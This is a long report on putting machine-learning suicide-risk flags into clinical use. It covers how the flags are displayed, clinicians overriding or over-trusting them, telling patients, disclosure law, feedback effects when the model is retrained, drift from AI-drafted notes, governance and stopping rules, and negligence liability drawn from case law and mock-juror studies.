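Decentrialz's *Implementation of suicide risk models in health systems*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives an estimated enrolment of 394,000 patients and an end date of 1 January 2026. The team doesn't appear to have published results by early December 2026. Any results will need to account for better recording, because clinicians who ask more patients about suicide will also hear about more attempts, which could make a helpful flag look useless. A separate study, listed in Veeva's *Pilot testing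 suicide risk prediction algorithms in primary care*, compares safety planning before and after flags began in Kaiser's Washington primary care clinics in October 2025. It isn't randomised, so its results will be harder to interpret.

### What form the score takes and what follows it

A tool can show a clinician a patient's risk as a percentage, a rank, or a yes or no. *Designing a Clinical Decision Support Tool That Leverages Machine Learning* describes a tool whose developers worked with Native American case managers, who all thought of suicide risk as either present or absent. The team therefore converted the probability into a yes or no and left room for the case managers' own observations, such as a patient crying.

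A simple flag is quick to read but doesn't show how weak the prediction is. "Top 1% for risk" sounds alarming even when 95 of every 100 people in that group won't attempt suicide within a year. The provider could add one line beneath the flag: "About 5 in 100 patients with this score attempt suicide within a year." The clinician should also see the date of the score and any important gaps in the data.

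The flag has to lead to a defined action, which should start with a conversation. Veterans' hospitals in the US also use a high-risk flag that clinicians set themselves. *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* lists the care these hospitals track after a patient is flagged, including a safety plan within seven days, at least four mental health visits in the first 30 days, and a case review after 80 to 100 days. That would be too much for everyone a model flags, but it suits patients whose risk a clinician has confirmed. The review date also prevents the label from staying on a patient's file indefinitely.

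The right threshold depends on the setting. *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care* (López-Fernández, Rodríguez Valderas and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert for emergency departments in Catalonia that clinicians, people with lived experience and carers are helping to design. They wanted the alert to miss as few people as possible in general emergency departments and to raise fewer false alarms in psychiatric ones, where staff would otherwise get too many alerts.

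### Why clinicians ignore flags

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing too many of them. Suppose the hypothetical provider has 2,000 visits a week and flags 5% of them. If each assessment takes 20 minutes, the flags add about 33 hours of work a week. Unless managers free up that time, clinicians will have to shorten the assessments or the rest of the visit. Clinicians in the US pilots already had several other alerts, and one case manager asked how many different algorithms were running.

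At the Australian clinic that monitored patients for missed medication, clinicians could choose whether to act on a flag. Thorpe and colleagues analysed 331 flags, of which the two clinicians followed up 71 and left 260. Many of their reasons for not following up were sensible. In 79 cases, the drug was probably one that people take only when they need it, so a gap between prescriptions meant little. In 68 cases, however, the clinician's only reason was that the patient had been seeing a family doctor, who the clinician assumed knew about the change.

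Checking sometimes showed that the software lacked information. Of the flags that the clinicians followed up, 46 concerned patients who were taking their medication, and others concerned people who had died, gone into hospital or been imprisoned. The clinicians took about 32 days on average to deal with these flags, and a 30-day suicide prediction would have expired by then. The flags were about medication, so the follow-up rate may not apply to suicide alerts, but the reasons probably do.

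Clinicians are also less likely to trust a score they can't explain. Staff in the two US pilots couldn't see why the model had flagged someone. Some of the flagged patients had recently changed medicines or gained new clinicians, which their case managers saw as progress. Other patients with several past admissions or attempts weren't flagged. A clinician who doesn't know the reason for a flag can't answer a patient who asks, "Why are you asking me this?"

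A list of the factors that raised the score would help clinicians, as long as they understand that these are statistical associations. A recent change of antidepressant may raise the score because doctors change medicines when patients are struggling, not because the new drug is dangerous. *Investigating how clinicians form trust* reports that clinicians found it useful to see the factors for and against a prediction and how uncertain it was, but trusted the tool only for low-risk uses, such as screening before an interview.

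### Why clinicians follow flags too readily

Clinicians can also make the opposite error and accept a score despite good evidence against it. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 102 people about software that infers mental states from phones and other sensors. It also discusses earlier research in which clinicians worried about deferring to such software even when it conflicted with the patient's own account. Scores based on health records raise the same problem. A clinician may hear an ordinary remark about tiredness as a warning sign because the patient was flagged, or may not ask about warning signs at all because there was no flag.

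Not every clinician leans this way. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* reports that psychiatrists preferred decision support derived from humans. A provider should therefore measure how its own staff respond to risk scores. In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, psychiatrists made their own prediction for each case, saw the model's prediction, and could then revise theirs. The hypothetical provider could do the same with old cases and include some deliberately wrong scores. If most clinicians change a correct judgement to match a wrong score, they need more training before the launch.

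The training shouldn't aim simply to raise trust, because more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. A Danish experiment, *Receiving Information on Machine Learning‐Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Psychiatric Services*, found that basic information about these systems increased psychiatric staff's trust in them.

### What to record when accepting or overriding a flag

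A good record lets someone who wasn't there understand the decision. It should contain:

- the flag, its date and the version of the model;
- who saw it, and when;
- what the clinician asked and what the patient said;
- the decision, with a reason specific to this patient;
- what help the clinician offered and whether the patient accepted it; and
- who will look at the case again, and when.

An override note that reads only "Alert not relevant" gives a later reader almost no information. A useful note, which takes a minute or two to write, might read: "Flag seen before today's visit. Asked about suicidal thoughts: none since May, no plan or intent. Recent medicine change was planned with her. Safety plan still current. Review on 14 June."

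An audit at an NHS trust in Essex gives a practical checklist for the assessment itself. In *Evaluation of Suicide Risk Assessment Documentation Standards in Psychiatric Outpatient Clinics*, Honarvar, Ashraf and colleagues (2026) checked records for suicidal thoughts, plans, intent, access to means, past self-harm, an overall judgement of risk and a safety plan. They reviewed 50 consultations, gave clinicians feedback and then reviewed 50 more. The share that recorded any history of self-harm rose from 28% to 76%. The audit was small and had no comparison group, but such feedback takes few resources.

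Requiring clinicians to explain every override has mixed effects. Thorpe and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians followed advice more often when they had to give a reason for overriding it, but warn that pressure from the software can also encourage uncritical acceptance. Tired clinicians will accept the advice if accepting takes one click and overriding takes six, so the provider should require the same short note for both.

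It is safer to keep the risk score in a separate alert log and put only the clinician's findings in the main notes. Otherwise every copy of the file will include the score, even long after it is no longer informative.

### Whether to tell patients

Staff in the two US pilots didn't tell patients about the flag. Kaiser's clinicians presented the questions as "checking in". If a new patient asked why they had been called, the case manager said HealthPartners had a new tool to identify people who might need more support. None of the clinicians interviewed thought they needed to mention the model.

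The strongest reason to tell patients that software flagged them is honesty. The flag may be the real reason a clinician calls, and a patient who later finds it in the records could conclude that the clinician's concern was insincere. Patients also can't correct a mistake in their data if they don't know that software is using it. Many also want to know. In *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, young patients and their carers accepted such tools if services protected the data and asked for informed consent.

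The main argument against telling patients about their risk is that it could distress them. Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022), in *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, interviewed 62 patients at three US health systems, including the two with pilots. Forty-two reacted positively to the idea of the model, 12 were ambivalent and eight were against it. Thirteen feared that contacting people about their risk could cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts. One expected to dwell on the news and end up at higher risk.

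Yarborough and colleagues reply that, according to a review of earlier studies, asking people about suicide doesn't give them suicidal thoughts and may reduce such thoughts. That supports asking the question, but telling someone "a computer has ranked you as high risk" is a different message, and the review's finding doesn't show whether it is safe. The interviews can't show this either, because most of the flagged patients didn't know about the flag.

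Stigma is a related worry. In the Catalan project, some advisers thought sharing the result would give patients more control, while others feared patients would see it as definitive or unchangeable. Patients who have been detained before may hear the result as a threat. Thirteen of the 62 US patients feared that a flag would lead to coercive treatment or legal consequences, and some of them had experienced forced admission or a police check at home.

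Telling patients about risk scores could build trust or damage it. In the Danish survey of psychiatric patients, four slides about machine learning raised trust slightly. But the slides described the software in general, not the respondents' own risk, so the survey supports informing everyone in advance more than any way of telling patients they have been flagged.

On balance, the provider should tell all patients before the launch that it uses the model, and ask how they would like to hear from staff if it flags them. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues propose a similar plan for sensor data, agreed with each patient, which covers what the service monitors, when it acts, and what happens if the patient disagrees with the software. When a flag prompts a conversation, the clinician can say:

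> "Our system looks through records for people who might need extra support, and it picked you out this week. It's often wrong, so I'd rather ask you. How have things been?"

This is truthful without giving a percentage, and the clinician can explain the percentage if the patient wants it. The patients whom Yarborough and colleagues interviewed strongly preferred to have this conversation with a mental health professional trained in suicide assessment, ideally a therapist they already knew. Most (50 of 62) also found it acceptable for the service to contact them first. If a patient is too distressed to follow the explanation, the clinician can deal with the crisis and explain the flag at a later visit.

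### Laws that require disclosure

Few laws settle whether patients must be told about an individual risk score, because most deal with the use of AI in general. Texas goes furthest among the US examples here. Since September 2025, practitioners there have had to tell patients if they use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's record. Another Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose their use of AI in relation to treatment, normally by the date the treatment starts. A general notice may satisfy both laws, so a patient could know that the clinic uses AI without knowing that it flagged her.

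Since January 2025, California law has required providers to include a disclaimer in messages written by generative AI about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover an internal risk flag, but it could cover an automatic message to flagged patients.

In the EU, patients have a stronger right to an explanation if the score largely determines a decision about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a case about credit checks, that people subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula isn't enough. The EU's AI Act also requires organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to help make decisions about them. These include triage software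 for emergency patients, so the duty is more likely to cover an alert in an emergency department than one in an outpatient clinic. The European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems in November 2025, so providers should check the current dates.

### If a score reaches police, insurers or a court

A score good enough to justify phoning a patient can do serious harm if staff pass it to the police. Officers may arrive at the home of someone who has no thoughts of suicide, and the visit can frighten the patient, alert the neighbours and turn violent. HIPAA allows a provider to share information to prevent a serious and imminent threat, but a statistical risk over the next 90 days doesn't by itself show that a threat is imminent. A clinician needs current evidence about the patient before calling the police.

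Risk scores may also be used for people in custody. *Suicide Risk Screening in Jails* describes a plan to run a model from the same family as those in the US pilots on about 6,000 people booked into two jails, using their earlier Medicaid claims. The plan aims to prevent suicides, a real danger in jails, but the same score could lead to isolation or constant observation, and prisoners have little power to object. The advisers in Catalonia called for separate ethical rules for people in police custody.

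A risk score can also harm a patient years later, when they apply for insurance. US health insurers generally can't refuse cover or charge more because of someone's medical history, but life and disability insurers often can. They usually get records through a form that the applicant signs. If that form covers the whole file and the file contains the score, a false alarm from five years ago could raise the premium or lead to a refusal. One patient who had tried to get life insurance told Yarborough and colleagues that they feared this. The provider should leave scores out of routine releases and check whether each request covers them.

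A risk score can influence a detention decision even if nobody cites it. A clinician who has seen the flag may judge an unclear answer more harshly and then write an assessment that appears independent. López-Fernández and colleagues argue that their system will avoid intrusive interventions caused by false alarms because the clinician or the patient makes the final decision. That safeguard isn't enough, because the person deciding may rely too heavily on the score. When detention is possible, a second clinician who hasn't seen the score should assess the patient, and the provider should bar staff from offering the score as evidence.

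### How successful outreach can make a model look wrong

After the launch, the provider can't judge the model just by comparing its predictions with what happens, because care prompted by the predictions changes the outcomes. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients and correctly predicts that 5% of them, or 50, would attempt suicide within a year without extra help. Outreach prevents 20 of these attempts, so the records show 30, or 3%. A manager who doesn't allow for the outreach will wrongly conclude that the model overestimates risk.

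Retraining on these records can make care worse. For example, another group of 1,000 patients might have a slightly lower risk, 4%, and get no outreach. The new training data would include 30 attempts in the first group and 40 in the second, so the retrained model would rank the second group higher. A provider that can contact only 1,000 people would then contact the lower-risk group. The table assumes that outreach prevents 40% of attempts in either group.

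| | Attempts in group 1 | Attempts in group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outreach | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Original model: outreach to group 1 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Retrained model: outreach to group 2 | 50 | 24 | 74 |

The retrained model rates group 1 as low risk, although those patients were safer only because someone was helping them. When the help stops, the number of attempts in the group returns to 50.

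Better recording can distort the results in the opposite direction. Suppose staff normally hear about only 60% of attempts. Before the programme, they would record 30 of the 50 attempts in group 1. Outreach then cuts the true number to 30, but staff now know these patients well and record every attempt. The files show 30 attempts both times, so the programme appears to have had no effect.

To guard against this, the provider should keep a dated record of every flag, call, appointment and safety plan, so that analysts know who got extra help. It should also keep the data from before the launch. If every flagged patient gets outreach, adding "received outreach" to the model isn't enough, because there are no similar patients without outreach to compare them with.

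The provider can get a comparison group in several ways. It can introduce the flag clinic by clinic in random order, as in the three-system trial. It can compare patients just above the threshold with those just below it, who are nearly as ill but get no outreach. If it can't contact everyone straight away, it can choose by lottery who is contacted first, while keeping ordinary care open to all. A small lottery would give only a rough estimate. If 100 of the 1,000 flagged patients wait and five attempt suicide, the true risk without outreach could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. For a more precise estimate, the provider would need several years of data or partners running the same programme.

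Until it has such a comparison, it should not automatically retrain the model on outcomes from flagged patients. Any new version should first run alongside the old one without affecting care. If the new version no longer flags many of the people currently receiving outreach, the team should find out why before switching.

### Drift and notes written by AI

Drift is a change in patients, care or records that makes a model less accurate over time. A clinic might start treating more teenagers, or a new form might record self-harm under a different code. The Catalan team is developing its model with records from 2014 to 2019 and expects to publish its main results in spring 2027. Anyone who wants to use such a model on patients will first have to check that it still works on more recent data.

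Suicide attempts take months to count, so the provider also needs measures that can reveal problems sooner. Each week it can check how many patients the model flags, how much information is missing and whether the average score has changed. If the number of flags jumps from 100 to 160 in a week, a faulty data feed is more likely than a sudden rise in suicidal patients.

The provider's ambient scribe could cause drift in a model that reads notes. If its drafts routinely include "denies suicidal thoughts" even when nobody asked, and busy therapists leave the phrase in, the model will still count it as a sign of lower risk. The model's own output can also feed into its training data. If the model flags a patient and the therapist mentions the flag during a session, the scribe can write "high suicide risk" in the note, and the next version of the model will count those words as new evidence.

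The data team should record whether software drafted each note, which version it was and how much the clinician changed. It should remove passages about earlier risk scores before training the model, then test the model separately on typed and AI-drafted notes. If the model performs much worse on AI-drafted notes, the provider can return to coded histories until it has fixed the problem.

### Incident reports and stopping rules

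Staff and patients need a simple way to report harm. Reports should cover flags that nobody answered, scores sent to the wrong person, calls that a partner overheard, and patients who felt threatened or stopped attending. A suicide by someone the model hadn't flagged deserves a review, but it doesn't in itself mean the software malfunctioned, since most suicides will occur among unflagged patients. Reviewers should ask whether the missing flag made anyone less careful.

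The managers should agree before the launch on what would make them pause the model. These thresholds are examples that a provider would need to adapt:

| Warning sign | Example threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered flags | More than 5% after two working days | Add staff or flag fewer patients |
| Sudden change in the number of flags | 25% in a week | Stop new flags and check the data |
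| Poor results for one group | Sensitivity clearly below the level before launch | Review whether to keep using the model |
| More detentions after flags | Any rise that assessments don't explain | Pause the flags and review each case |
| Score used outside care | One case | Block further sharing and tell the patient |

Reviewers should interpret a fall in sensitivity as cautiously as a fall in the number of attempts, because effective outreach can lower both. Pausing the flags must not cancel help that patients are already receiving, so the provider needs a plan for running the service without the model. Staff should practise this once before the launch, because a clinic that can't manage without the software for a day will find it very hard to switch it off when something goes wrong.

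### Giving service users a say in whether to continue

Many services consult patients while designing a tool, then let managers decide whether to keep using it. The Catalan advisory group, for example, is helping to choose thresholds and responses, but the project ends with a prototype. Yarborough and Stumbo, in *A stakeholder-informed ethical framework to guide implementation of suicide risk prediction models*, used focus groups, interviews and a survey of 1,357 people to advise health systems considering these models. This input can improve how a model is introduced, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a model that is hurting people.

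The hypothetical provider could give its patient-led committee the power to stop the model by approving it for only 12 months at a time. The flags would stop at the end of each period unless the committee voted to renew them. Managers would then have to show that the model helps, whereas a committee that could only recommend stopping would have to persuade the people who bought it.

To cast an informed vote, the members need to see the results for each group of patients, the incident reports with identifying details removed, the number of detentions that followed flags, and the cost compared with other ways of preventing suicide. The provider should pay them, and pay for an independent statistician who can explain the feedback problem. Besides the seats for people who have been detained, the provider should reserve some for people the model has flagged, since they know what happens after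 an alert. Members who use the provider's services need a written assurance that their votes won't affect their care.

One shocking death might lead the committee to mistakenly end a programme that prevents several suicide attempts a year. To reduce this risk, the provider can let the committee pause the model immediately but require it to review the full evidence before making a permanent decision. Members might also hesitate to challenge clinicians they depend on, and an outside chair would help with this. If managers think the committee is wrong, they can bring new evidence and ask for another vote, but the flags should stay off in the meantime.

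## Assigning liability when a decision goes wrong

Even if the hypothetical provider carefully tests and reviews its suicide risk model, a flagged patient may die, or a clinician may detain someone who was in no danger. Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck* notes that no body of case law applies negligence to medical AI. The provider has to work out who would be liable from ordinary negligence law and older cases about suicide.

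### What a claimant has to prove

A patient or relative who sues for negligence has to prove four things:

1. The defendant owed the patient a duty of care. Clinicians and care providers owe one to the people they treat.
2. The defendant breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the level of skill and caution that the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the circumstances.
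3. The breach caused the harm, meaning that the patient would probably have avoided it if the defendant had met the standard.
4. The patient suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates, such as injury or death.

English courts judge breach of duty by the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case about a man injured during electroconvulsive therapy. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what they did. Since a 1997 case called Bolitho, that opinion must also have a logical basis. US juries rely on expert witnesses in a similar way, and in both countries a clinician can meet the standard even if the patient dies.

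### When a suicide is foreseeable

Suicide makes causation harder to prove because the patient's own act comes between the clinician's mistake and the death. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Quick Takes on Illinois Supreme Court Opinions Issued Friday, December 28* describes the general rule that a voluntary suicide breaks the causal link. Claims against mental health clinicians can still succeed if the suicide was foreseeable, because preventing suicide is part of their job.

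The Illinois Supreme Court's *Stanphill v. Ortberg* (2018) closely parallels a case of a clinician overriding a model's flag, although the warning came from a paper form. Keith Stanphill saw the social worker Lori Ortberg for an hour on 30 September 2005. He ticked a box to say he had feelings of harming himself or others "most of the time". According to Ortberg's notes, he then denied having suicidal thoughts or a plan. She diagnosed an adjustment disorder and referred him to a counsellor who specialised in marital problems. He killed himself about six days later.

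By the trial in 2016, Ortberg didn't remember him and had to rely on her notes, which didn't name his antidepressant or say whether it was helping. An expert for the family testified that a competent social worker would have sent him to an emergency room or a psychiatrist. A defence expert replied that the patient had booked a future appointment, which a suicidal person wouldn't do. Another argued that a referral wouldn't have saved him, because a psychiatrist wouldn't have seen an imminent risk either.

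The jury awarded $1,495,151 but answered "No" when asked whether the suicide had been reasonably foreseeable to Ortberg, so the trial judge ruled for the defence. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the jury should have been asked whether a reasonable social worker would have foreseen it. Under that standard, a clinician can't avoid liability by failing to notice a danger that a competent colleague would have seen.

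In the UK, public hospitals also have duties under human rights law. UK Human Rights Blog's *Hospital had human rights duty to protect voluntary patient from suicide* (2012) summarises the case of Melanie Rabone, a 24-year-old voluntary inpatient who killed herself during two days of home leave to which her mother had objected. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital had to take reasonable steps against a "real and immediate" risk of suicide. According to the law firm Bevan Brittan (2012), such a risk is more than remote or fanciful and is "present and continuing". The ruling does not settle what duties providers have to outpatients.

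### Whether a flag is enough

An expert in the Rabone case put Rabone's risk of suicide at about 5% on the day she left hospital, 10% the next day and 20% the day after. In the 2018 test of REACH VET, about 0.05% of flagged veterans died by suicide within a month. Rabone's risk on the first day was about 90 times a flagged veteran's risk for the whole month. Without other evidence, a court is unlikely to find that such a flag made a death foreseeable.

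A family's lawyer would use different figures from the same test, which make the danger look much less remote. Flagged patients were 19 times as likely as others to die by suicide, and 5.2% attempted or died by suicide within the month.

Liability also depends on what the clinician failed to do. Berz explains that English courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the burden of preventing it and the usefulness of the defendant's activity. Economists express a similar idea with a formula: a precaution is worth taking if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. The formula helps explain why a weak prediction can oblige a clinician to talk to a patient without obliging them to detain the patient, though it isn't a legal test in England.

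In the earlier example, outreach that prevented one in ten suicide attempts and deaths needed about 193 contacts for each one it prevented. At 20 minutes per contact, that is about 64 hours of work, a modest amount to prevent one. A court could reasonably expect the provider to make those contacts, but not to detain all 193 people.

The same assumption makes causation hard to prove. If outreach prevents only one in ten attempts, nine in ten patients who attempt suicide after a missed call would have done so anyway. The claimant has to show a probability above 50% that the call would have prevented the attempt, so the statistics alone would not be enough even if outreach prevented 40% of attempts. The family would need evidence about the patient, such as a history of accepting help in a crisis. The defence could also point out that REACH VET's evaluation detected no effect on deaths. Some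 US states compensate patients for losing a smaller chance of a better outcome, but English courts generally don't in injury cases.

### The duty to protect other people

Clinicians can also owe a duty to someone who isn't their patient. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student in Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify. At the psychologist's request, the campus police briefly detained him, then let him go because he seemed rational. He later killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned.

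In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who knows, or should know by professional standards, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Reasonable care could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

A mental health clinician's duty to warn or protect people a patient might harm varies by state. California limits it to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, while Texas courts have rejected it. In 2016 the Washington Supreme Court let a jury decide whether a psychiatrist should have foreseen an attack by an outpatient who hadn't named the victims as targets.

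A suicide flag doesn't normally create a duty to protect other people, because it concerns danger to the patient. A violence score might be more relevant, but it ranks the patient's risk without identifying a likely victim. A score alone should therefore not be enough to create the duty in California, whereas in Washington a victim's family could use it as evidence that the attack was foreseeable.

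The ambient scribe could create a more immediate problem, because its transcript may contain a patient's threat that the therapist didn't hear. If the patient carries out the threat, the victim's family could argue that the therapist should have found it when checking the draft note.

### Five cases at the hypothetical provider

In the table, a flag "proves right" if the patient later attempts suicide. This is a judgement made in hindsight, and a 5% risk estimate may still have been accurate if the patient comes to no harm.

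| What happened | Likely defendants | Ground for a claim | Record that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows the flag, which proves right | Clinician and provider | Poor assessment or follow-up | Safety plan and dates of later contacts |
| Clinician follows the flag, which proves wrong | Clinician and provider | Unjustified detention or disclosure | Evidence of danger apart from the score |
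| Clinician overrides the flag, which proves right | Clinician and provider, perhaps the vendor | Failure to assess or refer | Reason for the override, written at the time |
| Clinician overrides the flag, which proves wrong | Nobody | None, because there was no harm | Override note, for the provider's own review |
| Nobody reads the flag and the patient attempts suicide | Mainly the provider | Unsafe system | Alert log, staff rota and response policy |

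#### When the clinician follows the flag

Suppose the model flags a man with depression, and he tells his therapist that he has a plan for suicide. She writes a safety plan with him and books another visit in three weeks. Ten days later, he takes an overdose. His family can't claim that she ignored the flag, but they can argue that three weeks was too long to wait. Their expert might cite the schedule at US veterans' hospitals, which calls for four visits in the first 30 days. If her care met professional standards, the overdose doesn't make her negligent.

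Suppose a patient convincingly denies suicidal thoughts, but a doctor has him detained because of a model's score. The patient could sue for unlawful detention as well as negligence. Pointing to the model would be a weak defence, since Berz argues that blindly relying on an output that contradicts the clinical evidence can itself breach the standard of care. If the doctor had only phoned to offer an appointment, the patient would usually have no harm to claim for.

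#### When the clinician overrides the flag

If the therapist sees the flag and decides that the man is safe, and he then dies, the dispute would resemble *Stanphill v. Ortberg*. The family would argue that a reasonable therapist would have asked more questions, and her best defence would be a specific note of what she asked and why she decided as she did. The family might also sue the vendor if the software had displayed the wrong patient's score or hidden an important limitation.

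In the focus groups reported in *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice*, hospital staff named liability more often than any other barrier. Many feared being held legally responsible if they didn't hospitalise a patient whom the model had rated as high risk.

If the patient is not harmed, nobody has a claim, however careless the override was. Managers also rarely hear about overrides that spared a patient an unnecessary admission. Clinicians who remember only the deaths have reason to admit too many people, so the provider should review good overrides as well as bad ones.

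#### When nobody reads the flag

Suppose the flag appears while the therapist is on sick leave and no deputy has access to it. She has probably done nothing wrong. The provider is the obvious defendant because it set up an alert without making sure someone would answer it.

The provider's own policy could become evidence against it. Bevan Brittan advises hospitals to follow their risk assessment policies or record clear reasons for departing from them. If the policy requires a response within two working days and the log shows none after ten, the family can easily argue breach. They must still prove that a response would probably have prevented the attempt.

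A clinician interviewed for *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* thought sharing access with a care team would reduce personal liability or at least spread it. Shared access protects patients when someone is away, but only if one named person has to respond. Otherwise each member of the team may assume a colleague has dealt with the flag.

### How mock jurors judged disagreements with AI

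Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a clinician who overrides a correct AI result could look worse than one who had no AI at all. In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, researchers gave 1,334 US adults hypothetical cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Each participant was asked only whether the radiologist had met their duty of care, according to *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025).

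The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI. The table gives four of the five versions of the brain bleed case.

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% |

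In the fifth version, the AI found the bleed, but participants learned that half of its positive results are wrong, which also made them more lenient towards the radiologist. The results were similar in the lung cancer case, where 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein, who led the trial, says that without such information people may assume AI is "magic and gets everything perfect".

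In March 2026 the same group published a second experiment in *Nature Health*, with 282 participants. In both versions of the case, the AI correctly flagged a scan but the radiologist missed the bleed. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. When the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, 74 of 140 (53%) sided with the patient.

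A second reading therefore seems to offer some legal protection, but the study didn't test why. AJMC (2026) notes that it also didn't test whether reading twice would help when the AI misses the abnormality. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

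An earlier experiment also suggests that agreeing with AI is safer for the doctor. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes mock jurors who judged a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose. They viewed the doctor more favourably when the doctor had accepted the AI's advice, especially advice to give standard care, even if the decision harmed the patient.

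#### What carries over to psychiatry

The penalty for overriding a correct AI result probably applies to suicide flags too. After a death, jurors may find a flag as persuasive as a correctly read scan. But the bleed was already there when the radiologist looked, whereas a flag predicts a suicide that the patient may not have decided on. A psychiatric patient can also answer questions, which gives the clinician evidence that the model lacks.

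Telling jurors how often flags are wrong might help a clinician even more in psychiatry than in radiology. Half of the AI's positive results in the radiology trial were wrong, while about 95% of REACH VET's flags were not followed by a suicide attempt or death within the month.

The error rate among unflagged patients could mislead jurors. In the REACH VET test it was only about 3 in 10,000, but it would have been only about 3.6 in 10,000 if the model had flagged nobody. The low rate therefore shouldn't count for much in defense of a clinician who treated an unflagged patient as safe.

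Clinicians could imitate the double reading by recording their own view of a patient's risk before opening the flag, then noting whether the flag changed it. This works only if the clinic asks every patient about suicide. If the clinic uses flags to decide whom to ask, clinicians need to see the flag first. Nobody has tested whether such a procedure would affect jurors in a suicide case.

All these participants decided alone and with few details, whereas the jury in *Stanphill v. Ortberg* heard four experts. The results also matter less in England, where judges decide clinical negligence claims without a jury.

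### The UK statement of July 2026

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a legal statement by senior lawyers and academics. It doesn't bind judges, though the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects courts to consider it (*AI and liability*, 2026). The Taskforce concludes that ordinary negligence law can deal with most harm involving AI.

In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Clyde & Co applies the taskforce's statement to clinical negligence and expects the Bolam test to remain central. A clinician who doesn't understand a tool well enough, or doesn't check its output, risks being found negligent. A clinician might also be negligent for not using AI. The statement's example is a radiologist who has no logical reason for ignoring an effective system for finding tumours.

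AI isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and a hospital can't be liable for it the way an employer is liable for staff. But hospitals have a duty to patients that they can't delegate. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the statement's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer. Mishcon de Reya adds that the trust can be liable even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the tool's use.

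The statement also covers cases where nobody can reconstruct what the AI did. If a defendant should have kept a record and didn't, the court may interpret the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Experts may fill other gaps by running experiments on the software. If several parties' failures contributed to the same injury, a claimant may need to show only that a particular failure contributed materially.

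The rule on missing records gives the hypothetical provider a strong reason to keep every version of the model and a log of its flags. In *Stanphill v. Ortberg*, the trial took place more than ten years after the appointment. If the provider deletes that log after six months, the evidence could be gone before anyone sues.

### Whether a clinician must defer to a more accurate model

Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, malpractice law will require doctors in some fields to use them. The argument for such a duty is that doctors who reject the advice of a model that is right more often than they are will harm more patients on average.

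Berz replies that failing to defer to a more accurate machine is not in itself negligent. Negligence depends on whether the clinician acted reasonably with the particular patient. A model that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular specialist, and may do worse for patients who were rare in its training data. The clinician also needs enough information to judge whether to trust a recommendation.

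According to Berz, clinicians have a duty to follow AI advice only if regulators have approved the tool, a respected body has endorsed it, it suits the patient, and the clinician can understand the reasons for its output in clinical terms. A clinician who then departs from the advice should have to explain why. Evidence that the model works poorly for similar patients could be a sufficient reason, but general unease about AI would not.

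This suits suicide prediction better than a general duty to defer. A flag is usually a reason to assess someone, and the assessment supplies evidence that the model didn't have. England also lacks the endorsement that Berz requires. Since 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance there, has told clinicians not to use risk assessment tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. A vendor might argue that this advice doesn't cover machine learning, but a clinician who gave a score little weight could cite it in defence.

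### Whether clinicians should carry the blame alone

*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) argues that it is unfair to hold only the clinician liable when an institution has chosen the tool and designed the work around it. In a hypothetical example, a clinic installs an accurate system, makes doctors responsible for checking its output, and gives each doctor more patients because checking is quick. The doctors have too little time to think, so most accept what the system recommends. They risk becoming "liability sponges", people who absorb the blame for a machine's mistakes.

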